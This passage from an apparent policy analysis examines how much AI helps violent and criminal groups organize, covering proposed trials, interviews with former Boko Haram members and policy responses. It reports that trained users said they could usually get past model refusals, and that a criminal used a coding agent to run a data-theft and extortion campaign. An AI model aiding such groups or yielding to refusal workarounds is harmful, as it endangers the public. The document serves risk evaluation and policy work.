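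The volunteers don't fear arrest. That fear may make real plotters panic or become more careful, and AI might affect both reactions. Using AI in the float project also carries no risk, but the researchers could add some by passing a small random share of each group's AI conversations to the rival team. This would imitate a provider that notices suspicious use and reports it. The volunteers would have to agree to this beforehand. Nobody knows what share would be realistic, so the researchers should try several.

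Refusals can bias the result in either direction. Model A in RAND's study refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to the internet, so the study could not show what the model would have added without safeguards. The float project has the opposite problem, because a model has no reason to refuse help with a parade. Its result would apply to attackers whose requests all look innocent or whose model has no safeguards. Removing the safeguards for a trial does not always solve the problem. Anthropic found that a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards still occasionally refused dangerous biology tasks or did them badly.

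A trial that finds no significant difference does not by itself show that AI is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as harmless, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. RAND's trial would have failed this test with a limit of half a point, because the 90% confidence interval the test uses extends to about 0.6 points in AI's favor.

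Models change faster than researchers can run large trials. SecureBio suggests that safety researchers might repeat a large laboratory trial once a year, but not for every new model. It proposes recording in detail how participants use AI, then building cheaper tests around the advice that helped or misled them. If a new model no longer makes a mistake that ruined many groups' work, researchers have some reason to expect more uplift. A reader of SecureBio's article adds that a finding that a model helps stays valid longer than a finding that it doesn't, since a more capable successor will presumably help too.

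Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores with a statistical model, but so far there is too little evidence to build one. Their list of public trials contains only nine uplift ratios, from five studies that used different tasks and scoring.

### Safe stand-ins and ethical limits

The uplift ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues use can mislead when success is rare. If nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a warning that AI has made a new kind of harm possible. But if the true success rate without AI is 5%, there is about a 36% chance that none of 20 groups without AI will succeed, so the warning could come from bad luck in the comparison group.

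The ratio is useful only if performance on the harmless task predicts performance on the dangerous one. To choose better tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing each by 18 characteristics, including how much coordination it requires and how easily others could detect it. Researchers would calculate how similar two tasks are, then check whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. Building a float in secret, for example, should score as more similar to a covert plot than writing a product proposal does.

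Researchers can check whether results from the float project predict results on other secret but harmless projects. They cannot compare those results with uplift on a real plot. The proposed standard of proof also needs work. In the main text, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that results on a harmless task should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks, but in the appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%.

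Trials that ask for attack plans are realistic, but they produce dangerous documents and may teach participants something harmful. RAND kept its cells' work on a protected network, and Anthropic gives models without safeguards only to people it trusts. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes register such studies in secure archives and have independent experts review the methods before anyone collects data. This would hold researchers to their original plans without publishing sensitive material, though most outsiders still could not check the work.

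A harmless project avoids much of this conflict, because researchers can publish its rules and scoring without revealing anything about weapons. The researchers must still tell volunteers that a rival team will watch them and which of their messages it may read, and must prevent that team from accessing anything else. They must also let volunteers leave at any time and may not threaten them, so no ethical trial can fully reproduce the pressure on members of a violent group.

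## What is known from actual use by violent and criminal groups

Members of real violent groups fear arrest, distrust newcomers and have to find their own supplies, so studying their use of AI can reveal things that no ethical trial can. But they are not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so it is hard to tell what difference it made. Researchers rely on accounts from former members, court files and AI company records, all of which are incomplete.

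### What former Boko Haram members described

The most detailed evidence comes from Nigeria. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a study of the jihadist group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of two rival factions, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and JAS. Juelich (2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026 in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. Most of the AI use the interviews cover took place in 2024, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

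Both factions had set up special AI units of five to 20 people. The units put questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed the accounts and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they passed their questions to a commander or the unit and waited for an answer.

Much of the training came from outside the groups. Former ISWAP members said foreign instructors visited their camps between 2023 and 2025, brought laptops and gave practical lessons. Between 30 and 50 leaders and selected fighters reportedly attended one session. Former JAS members said other jihadist contacts had trained them.

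The groups asked AI about weapons, plans, logistics and operational security before their operations, sought advice on changing tactics during an attack, and used it to review what had gone wrong afterwards. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Juelich calls AI an "operational assistant" and argues that attention to chemical and biological weapons has obscured this everyday use. Some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group used AI only for conventional ones.

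The models sometimes refused, but trained users said they could usually get an answer anyway. The study did not test whether they could still do this with the latest safeguards, which developers say have improved since 2024.

### Organizational and technical effects

The interviews describe both kinds of uplift. The last column of the table suggests records that could confirm each account.

| What former members reported | Kind of help | Records that could confirm it |
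|---|---|---|
| More powerful explosives | Technical | Investigators' reports on explosions before and after the group began using AI |
| Repairing and using captured weapons | Technical | Chat logs, and weapons recovered later |
| Smaller, better-coordinated units | Organizational | Numbers of attackers and losses in each raid |
| Reviews of past attacks | Organizational | Chat logs, and whether the group repeated its mistakes |
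| Advice on operational security | Organizational | Arrests and intercepted messages over time |

One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 people on an attack and lost 60 of them. He said it learned, with AI's help, that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense. This is organizational help, but the group chose a different kind of raid rather than using AI to replace 180 fighters.

Running the AI also took people, so the units, if anything, added jobs instead of removing them. A large organization can easily spare the staff, but a cell of four could not assign anyone to the work full-time. ISS Today's *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* reports that each military field leader commands around 400 fighters, so even a unit of 20 would be only 5% of one leader's force.

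The reviews after attacks may be more relevant to small groups. Italy's Red Brigades stopped learning from arrests once secrecy kept members from discussing them, and a chatbot might let one leader analyze a failure without a meeting. But Boko Haram's experience cannot show whether AI would help a cell hiding in a city, because Boko Haram has camps where people can meet and talk.

Boko Haram's leaders also seem to face the conflict between control and efficiency that Shapiro describes. They limited AI to trusted, trained people of certain ranks so that they could oversee its use, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). This presumably delayed answers to the fighters who needed them.

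According to ASIS International, the study also argues that improvements in recruitment, intelligence, procurement and communication can reinforce one another and make possible operations that no single improvement would. The same reasoning applies when an evaluator multiplies estimates for each stage of a plot. The study's argument is a reasonable hypothesis, but the interviews cannot test it. The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and it does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

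### How far the interviews can be trusted

Several things make the basic account credible. Juelich interviewed people about twice each on average, and members of rival factions described similar units and outside training. She says in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that she had worked on the group for almost a decade and still needed to spend a lot of time building trust.

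DW reports that staff at Moonshot, an organization that works against online threats, found extremists elsewhere sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. This supports the claim that extremists teach one another to use AI, but it is not evidence of what happened in Boko Haram's camps.

Checking the details would require other kinds of evidence. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that AI companies may notice suspicious users and intelligence agencies may hold classified reports, but nobody can currently combine these with interviews like Juelich's. She called the interviews "not perfect" alone and said they would be much more valuable alongside the other evidence.

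The group's rules barred some witnesses from using the tools, so they could only repeat what a commander said had come from AI. Even a direct user who correctly reported that the bombs became more powerful might be wrong about the reason. Juelich found that knowledge of AI travels between jihadist groups by the same routes as weapons skills and battlefield tactics, so human experts may have been responsible for some of the improvement that members attributed to chatbots.

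Attack statistics cannot show how much AI helps violent groups. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that ISWAP's attacks rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025. The group had used AI since 2023, so any effect on the number of attacks must have come after a delay. The increase also has other possible explanations. ISS Today emphasizes Boko Haram's human informants, including members who live as farmers and traders, and men its leaders send into communities days before an assault.

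Even so, the study should raise estimates of how much these groups use AI. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, had described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging and showing "little sophistication", with video editing as one example. Outsiders can see propaganda but rarely see planning, so they probably underestimated how much planning involved AI. The interviews are good evidence of that underestimate, but much weaker evidence of how many additional attacks succeeded.

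### Counting cases that involve AI

Lists of incidents cover more countries, usually in less depth. Tech Against Terrorism, the nonprofit behind the benchmark of terrorist misuse, keeps a tracker of extremist and other mass violence. According to a notice from Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime prevention organization, the tracker lists more than 30 publicly known cases in which AI gave practical help. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the nonprofit links them to more than 70 deaths.

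ICCT's October 2026 review examines twelve violent plots in which chatbots gave support. It focuses on Europe and North America and leaves out cases that involved only propaganda. Some of the twelve may also be in the tracker, so adding the two totals could count some plots twice. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) documents a sharp increase in plots involving AI that year.

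We would expect more cases involving AI even if it made no difference, because more people of every kind were starting to use it. Suppose there are 50 plots a year and plotters are as likely as anyone else to use chatbots. If the share of people who use chatbots rises from 10% to 40%, the number of plots involving AI rises from 5 to 20, although there are no more plots than before and nobody has become more dangerous. Investigators would also find more chatbot conversations once they started checking for them.

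The public often learns little about what AI contributed to a case. ICCT's review opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege that he used AI in the possible planning, but the details remain secret. He might have received a detailed plan or only asked for the school's opening hours.

Automated classification can make the problem worse. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, includes an AI-generated explanation that describes the role of chatbots as "pivotal" because they provide information that facilitates harm. That standard is too broad, since it would also cover a road map used to drive to an attack. The entry does not establish what the attackers would have done without a chatbot.

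McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned group used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the November 2025 bombing in Delhi. But investigators also mentioned YouTube in their charges. If the group could have learned the same things from videos, ChatGPT may only have saved it time.

The tracker's death toll has the same limitation. Suppose AI raised the chance of success from 40% to 50% for every attack behind those 70 deaths. On average, a fifth of the successful attacks would have failed without AI, so about 14 of the deaths would be due to it. If AI made no difference to the chance of success, none of the deaths would be due to it, but the tracker would still record 70.

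To estimate how much the model helped, investigators would need to know whether the plotters had already found the information elsewhere, whether the model's advice was correct, and whether they followed it. In another article, GNET found that AI did not appear to have given attackers a capability they would have struggled to get by other means in any of the cases then public.

Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, says gains from AI "may be incremental rather than dramatic" and expects them to matter more to lone attackers than to organized groups, according to Computer Weekly. He also suggests that a chatbot could give technical advice that would otherwise require a specialist contact. This would also be organizational help, because the attacker would need to trust one fewer person. Case files are likely to miss it because there would be no contact with a specialist to record.

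### Criminals who do a team's work

It is easier to see AI replacing people in cybercrime, because much of the work passes through the AI provider's systems. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The agent did much of the hacking, helped decide which data to take and wrote the threats. Anthropic said such an operation would otherwise have required a team.

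This is much closer to a count of people replaced than anything in the terrorism cases. However, it is the company's judgment, since nobody watched a team without AI attack the same 17 organizations. Companies can also report only the users they catch, who may be less capable or more active than most, so the known cases could make a typical user look either weaker or stronger.

Data theft is also unusually well suited to software, because the criminal does all the work at a computer, loses little if an attempt fails, and can then try another company. A violent cell has to collect and carry supplies, and its first mistake may put every member in prison. AI that replaces a team of hackers might therefore replace only the planner in a violent group.

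Even in cybercrime, the effect on the whole field seems smaller than this case suggests. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, cite research by Hughes, Collier and Thomas for the claim that criminals' adoption of AI has not yet significantly disrupted the cybercrime ecosystem. A few people may gain a great deal while most gain little, and an average across the field would hide those large gains.

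### The skeptics' argument

In their May 2026 article in West Point's *CTC Sentinel*, Glazzard and colleagues also argue in detail that people overstate what AI does for terrorists. They examine which actions a technology makes possible for its users, including actions its designers never intended. In their view, terrorists adopt a tool if it gives them a useful capability, is easy to obtain and use, and has the effect they want.

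AI is widely available, since many models are free and simple to use, although only 13% of people in Chad had internet access in 2025. Glazzard and colleagues accept that AI speeds up propaganda and research on targets, but terrorists could already do that research from a laptop, and chatbots add errors. The evidence therefore suggests that AI makes terrorists more efficient but doesn't give them new capabilities. They find little support for the idea that AI could automate radicalization, which depends heavily on personal relationships, or lead terrorists to new kinds of weapons. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons but never demonstrated a serious operational capability.

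They are equally doubtful about the effect of AI propaganda. People resist persuasion and pay attention to very little of what they see, and everyone else can now produce more content too. A religious movement may also lose authority if its followers learn that a machine wrote its message.

Past warnings about terrorism make them even more cautious. Fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction helped justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Later, leaders warned of terrorist cyberattacks, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organization. Meanwhile, terrorists turned to knives and vehicles. Spending money and attention on an imagined catastrophe leaves less for countering more likely attacks, and repeated warnings can make a danger seem more plausible without new evidence.

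Other researchers share parts of this view. CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Writing for the Hudson Institute about the limits of the "pandemonium narrative" around the Islamic State's innovation, Broekaert and Clarke describe AI as one in a long series of technologies that extremists have misused. They doubt the most alarming predictions but still call AI a novel and dangerous tool.

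The skeptics are right that the public cases do not show a transformation. But evidence is lacking partly because there has been little research. Glazzard and colleagues note that a systematic review of 28 studies on AI and terrorism found only one that addressed the benefits of easier access to information, and only in passing. They themselves analyze propaganda, recruitment, reconnaissance and attack methods, but say little about whether AI could reduce the number of people a plot needs.

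Juelich's study, published two months later, also weakens some of their supporting points. They cite an unpublished paper in which the terrorism researcher Thomas Hegghammer says that jihadists appear not to be using generative AI because they have no operational need for it. In Juelich's study, former Boko Haram members described using it extensively. Poor internet access matters less if a small unit can go online for everyone else, and worries about religious authority evidently did not stop commanders asking AI for military advice.

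The distinction between efficiency and capability is also less reassuring with a secret group than with an ordinary business. In the earlier example, a cell that halved its preparation time almost doubled its chance of staying undetected, so it would succeed much more often without doing anything new. The same would be true of four people who could carry out a familiar plot that used to need twelve. The skeptics' strongest reply is that many attackers choose methods so simple that AI could save them little preparation time and replace no accomplices.

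### Observations that would distinguish the two views

The disagreement is partly about the future, so it helps to state in advance what would count as evidence. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions about a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack. Similar predictions about how AI helps groups organize could be tested on ordinary plots, which are far more common.

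| Observation | If AI brings modest efficiency | If AI changes what groups can do |
|---|---|---|
| People involved in plots of similar complexity | About the same number | Fewer |
| Time from first purchase to attack | Slightly shorter | Much shorter, or unchanged for much harder plots |
| Share of plots completed | Little change | Higher, especially for complicated plots |
| How the authorities first learn of plots | A similar mix of clues | Fewer clues from requests to strangers for help |

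The first comparison has to account for how complex the plots are. Lone attackers already carried out 93% of fatal terrorist attacks in the West over five years, according to Africanews' *Global terrorism deaths surge by 11% in 2024* (2025), so the average group can hardly get smaller. We would learn almost nothing about AI from more stabbings by individuals, but much more from a series of cells of three or four attempting plots that used to take a dozen people. Researchers should decide how to score complexity, for example by counting the separate tasks a plot requires, before they look at which plots involved AI.

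Preparation time is hard to measure. Glazzard and colleagues warn that studies of how fast people radicalize depend on uncertain start and end points and on information gathered afterwards. Studies of planning have the same problems, since a plotter may talk about violence for years before doing anything. A dated event such as the first purchase is a better starting point, though measuring from it misses any time that AI saved beforehand.

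The share of plots completed in the European Union has not risen so far. According to Europol, it fell from 59% of 58 attacks in 2024 to 49% of 45 in 2025, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

These numbers are too small for researchers to detect even a fairly serious effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, they would need about 390 plots from before the change and 390 from after it. At 50 plots a year, that is nearly eight years of data on each side. If only a quarter of plotters used AI, and they gained ten points while the rest gained nothing, the overall rise would be 2.5 points and the comparison would need about 16 times as many plots. Police may also use AI to catch more plotters, which could hide the effect completely.

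Plotters' requests to other people for help might show a change sooner. Such a request was the first clue in 12 of the 68 foiled plots that Strom and colleagues studied. If chatbots are replacing some accomplices, this kind of clue should be rarer among plotters who use AI than among similar plotters who don't. Undiscovered plots will be missing from both groups, but investigators could begin the comparison with their existing case files.

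## Whether developers and governments should adopt such measures

Developers and governments have to decide whether to measure how much AI helps violent groups organize, and then what to do with the results. The tests mainly cost money. Some possible responses, such as reading users' conversations or withholding a model, would place a much larger burden on people who have done nothing wrong. One can therefore reasonably support the tests and still oppose many of the responses.

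### The case for measuring organizational help

Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. In *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that AI companies have done much less about these attacks than about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He compares two pairs of attacks and attributes most of the difference in deaths to knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI could help with. The death tolls in the table are his, and the last column is a rough judgment.

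| Attacks | People killed | Main perpetrators | Likely main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon (2013) and Oklahoma City (1995) | 5 and 168 | 2 and 2 | Technical skill, materials and target |
| San Bernardino (2015) and Paris (2015) | 14 and 130 | 2 and 10 | Organization |

The Oklahoma City and Boston bombings do little to support tests of organizational help. Two people were mainly responsible for each, so the deadlier attack, in Oklahoma City, did not come from a larger group. By Brobst's own account, the Oklahoma City bombers had military training and built a much larger and more complex bomb, while the Boston bombers followed instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine. Brobst concludes that better access to information made the difference, but the Boston bombers already had instructions, and a chatbot might not have made up for their lack of training. The target mattered too,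 since most of the Oklahoma City victims died because part of a building collapsed.

The other pair fits his argument better. A married couple carried out the San Bernardino attack, while ten men attacked Paris in three coordinated teams with the Islamic State's backing. On average, each Paris attacker killed 13 people and each San Bernardino attacker killed seven. The fivefold difference in the number of attackers explains more of the gap than the roughly twofold difference in deaths per attacker, and an AI model could not have supplied ten people who were willing to die. Luck also affected the death toll, because the bombers at a crowded football stadium in Paris failed to get inside.

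Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism thinks AI narrows the gap between small and large organizations, because a handful of committed people can now assemble capabilities that used to require an intelligence service. He wants developers to test for terrorist misuse separately, instead of assuming that their tests for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons cover it.

No trial has shown that AI narrows this gap for violent groups, and Hadley himself expects existing terrorist organizations to adopt AI slowly. He worries more about people who radicalize alone online, whom a trial with teams would miss. His organization runs a benchmark of the kind he recommends, so it has an interest in the outcome. But a separate category makes sense even if he is wrong about the gap, because a test of biological knowledge cannot measure how well a model helps with a shooting or a fundraising campaign.

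CSIS expects AI to matter most in propaganda, recruitment, radicalization, disinformation, operational support and keeping organizations running. It also says AI "does not replace organizational infrastructure" and predicts that less capable attackers will become only modestly more competent. Both claims could be true if AI helps an existing organization run better but cannot create one. In that case, established groups such as Boko Haram might gain more than a new cell of four, and evaluators who tested only small teams would underestimate the danger.

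### Objections and replies

One objection is that rarely used weapons may account for most of the expected harm. Suppose conventional terrorism kills 5,000 people a year and AI raises that by 10%, or 500 deaths. Suppose AI also doubles the yearly chance of a biological attack that would kill 10 million people, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. That adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. But if the original chance was 1 in 100,000, doubling it adds 100. Nobody knows the real chance well enough to say which kind of attack matters more.

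However, this objection concerns which weapons to worry about, and organizational help matters for all of them. A group planning a biological attack also has to stay together, acquire materials and avoid detection, and in the stage model, doubling its chance of success at any of these counts as much as doubling it for the technical work. A developer who accepts the objection should still test organizational help, starting with plots that involve CBRN weapons. The objection is a stronger argument against Brobst's proposal that companies treat conventional threats as about equally important.

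Another difficulty is that planning and budgeting are ordinary skills. If a safety policy set a threshold at "can draw up a competent plan", every leading model would cross it. A developer could instead set the threshold at a result, such as two people with AI doing work that normally takes four. This is more precise, but a model that helps violent groups this much would probably help small businesses just as much, which is a reason to sell it. Withholding such a model on these grounds alone would be hard to justify, so crossing the threshold should usually lead to milder measures, such as closer monitoring.

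A model that refused most organizational requests would fail many legitimate users. The details of a request sometimes reveal a possible danger. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a request for Claude's help with a grant application. The paperwork was ordinary, but the proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and Anthropic's systems blocked the request. Some scientists do such research lawfully, so even this request did not prove bad intent. Most organizational requests reveal even less, so refusals can be only a small part of the response to organizational uplift.

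Publishing the results could also help attackers choose a model. Attackers would learn little from an overall score that they couldn't learn by trying several free chatbots in an afternoon. But evaluators should share the riskier details, such as which advice best helped teams avoid detection, only with the developers and authorities who need them.

But secrecy makes results harder to check. According to Mascaro, Anthropic said it could not verify the findings of GAO's covert tests. Hadley wants benchmarks to be public so that others can compare models and criticize the methods. A sensible compromise would be to publish the description of the group, the scoring rules and the overall results, but restrict access to the requests and answers.

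Finally, a test is a waste of money if its result would not change anyone's decision. Suppose monitoring users costs $10 million a year, including the value of their lost privacy. Monitoring prevents $50 million of harm if AI can replace members of violent groups and $2 million if it cannot, and the developer thinks the two are equally likely. Without a test, monitoring has an expected net benefit of $16 million. With a perfect test, the developer would monitor only if AI can replace members, and the expected net benefit would be $20 million. The test is worth up to $4 million, which is more than the $1.3 million in wages for the simplest float trial.

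Such a measure could still be valuable to others. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can serve as "coordination points for governance decisions", because a worrying result can build support for safety requirements. They also argue that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a certain kind of software flaw in one benchmark. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them within several attempts.

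Developers should decide in advance what they will do about a bad result, and not remove existing protections because of a good one.

### What a result could change

If trials found that AI substantially helped small groups organize, providers could monitor an account's whole activity instead of judging each request separately. A request for help with a delivery schedule looks harmless on its own, but suspicious if the same user has spent a week asking about a planned attack. Reviewers could use detailed trial results to focus on the kinds of help that made the most difference to a group.

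Providers already suspend some accounts. According to GAO, its investigators triggered suspensions as well as refusals but still obtained a plan from every platform, so suspending an account does not necessarily stop the person behind it. In some cases it may be more useful for a reviewer to look at the account and decide whether to call the police.

Results could also improve the thresholds in frontier safety policies, most of which include little detail about a group's size or money. A better threshold might read: "Four people without specialist training, with $15,000 and four months, can complete the test project to a standard that otherwise requires at least eight people." The developer would also have to specify which tools the comparison teams may use and what it will do if the model crosses the threshold. An outsider could then check whether the developer had kept its promise, which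 is almost impossible with a phrase such as "moderately resourced".

Releasing a downloadable model needs more caution because the developer cannot reverse it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can rule out misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding what a model can do. Developers can give evaluators an advantage by letting them test versions without safeguards or train the model further. Once anyone can download the model, attackers can do nearly the same things and have more time to do them.

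Hadley proposes that developers try to remove the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model before releasing it, and then publish the results. If the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is very capable, he thinks a limited release, or none, may be justified. He also says open-weight models have great benefits, including lower costs, better privacy and less dependence on a few large companies.

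A developer deciding whether to release a model openly should compare it with the best model people can already download. Suppose three people with the existing model can do the work of five. If the new model also requires three people, withholding it would prevent little organizational help. If it requires only two, releasing it would let violent groups do the same work with one fewer person. The developer would then have to weigh that harm against the benefits to everyone else, and could delay the open release while keeping the model available through its own service.

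Some of the most useful responses might not involve the model. If trials showed that AI can replace a group's planner but not the people who collect its supplies, governments could do more to help shops and suppliers report suspicious purchases. If AI greatly improved fundraising, payment companies could check new charities more carefully. If plotters with AI asked fewer people for help, police would receive fewer of the tips that now expose many plots and would need other ways to find them. Hadley also wants companies that run altered models for paying customers to check who those customers are. These measures could work even against groups that run a model on their own computers.

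### The cost to privacy and lawful organizing

Monitoring accounts would affect many more innocent people than terrorists. Suppose a provider has 500 million accounts, and one in a million belongs to someone planning an attack. If a system flagged half of these 500 people and 0.01% of everyone else, it would flag 250 plotters and about 50,000 innocent users, or 200 for every plotter. If each review took half an hour, about 13 full-time employees could review them all in a year. A large company could easily afford the staff, so the main harm would be to the 50,000 innocent users whose private conversations a stranger had read.

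These false alarms would probably be spread unevenly. A union planning a strike, a protest movement and a shelter for abused women may recruit people, raise money, arrange transport and keep their plans secret. Researchers and journalists who study extremism also ask alarming questions. If such people made up 1% of users and received half of the false alarms, each would have a 1 in 200 chance of being flagged, about 100 times the risk for other users. Some would stop using AI for lawful political work, and others might switch to downloaded models that no provider can monitor.

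Brobst wants AI companies to help police and intelligence agencies identify accounts used for illegal activity, even when the conversations on them do not break the provider's rules. This might catch a careful group that never mentions violence to a chatbot. It could also give the police the names of many people whose only suspicious act was to organize something in private. In this example, a provider that reported every flagged account without checking it would be wrong 99.5% of the time.

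Providers could avoid much of this harm by requiring a reviewer to find evidence of a violent purpose, not just of organizing, before contacting the police. They would also publish how many accounts they had reviewed, how many they had reported and how many reports had led to charges. Plotters who revealed nothing about their purpose would go unnoticed, but this is probably acceptable, because monitoring strict enough to catch them would have to treat ordinary political activity as suspicious.

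Governments might not leave this choice to companies. Brobst warns in Breaking Defense that a major attack involving AI could lead to compulsory data collection and surveillance, and he hopes that earlier voluntary action will prevent this. But a government with a much broader definition of extremism could later use a monitoring system that a company built voluntarily. CSIS expects AI to strengthen counterterrorism "often at substantial risk to privacy and civil liberties", and calls for institutional safeguards and regulatory oversight. Governments should put these in place before providers expand their monitoring, because the monitoring will be harder to limit afterwards.

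### What official tests cover now

Official testing in the United States concentrates on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

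The order does not mention terrorism, and its section on criminals is about illegal access to computers. It also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The government therefore could not use this process to block a model because it helped violent groups organize.

The main civilian testing body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the administration renamed it. Its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says it will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This wording allows for other subjects, but the page does not name terrorism or help with organizing.

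CAISI seems to have much of the access it would need to test how much models help groups organize. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 that let the center test models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, the agreements allow classified tests, and experts from across the government can take part. The center could add terrorism specialists to these tests without negotiating a new kind of access, though it would still need money and volunteers for trials with groups.

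The center's independence is less certain. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report from the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by early November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A test of organizational help would require many judgments about what counts as a realistic group or a serious result, and outsiders would have little reason to trust those judgments if they could not see how the center made them.

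On November 24, six days after GAO released its report, the center asked for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which the center now uses in place of "AI".) Researchers can now respond by recommending that evaluators record team size, preparation time and contacts with outsiders. These additions would require little extra work in a trial that already uses teams.

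Britain's AISI has done more work relevant to organizational help, although it has not published a trial of how violent groups organize. It runs agent tasks as well as biological studies, and its researchers took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' large experiment on political persuasion. In July 2026 it and the American center jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of the open-weight model Kimi K3. The two institutes could partner again to share the cost of a large trial that studies groups.

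The US Congress has begun to pay more attention to terrorism specifically. Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked GAO to investigate how people could misuse AI, will become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027. Mascaro reports that one of her first hearings will be about AI risks and ways to improve safety. Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, wrote in December that the US government is "slowly waking up" to the danger.

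Earlier efforts deal more directly with how terrorists use AI. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026) describes a March request for the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to review how extremists exploit new technology, with an emphasis on propaganda and radicalization. GAO accepted the request but was still waiting for available staff, according to MeriTalk's *Rep Pfluger Warns of AI Threat Seeks GAO Probe*.

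MeriTalk also reported that the House had passed a bill by the same congressman, August Pfluger, requiring the Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorist groups' use of generative AI every year. The bill was then in a Senate committee, and it will lapse if it does not become law before the new Congress begins in January. The assessments could help evaluators choose realistic groups to test and estimate how many such groups use AI, though they would not measure uplift by themselves.
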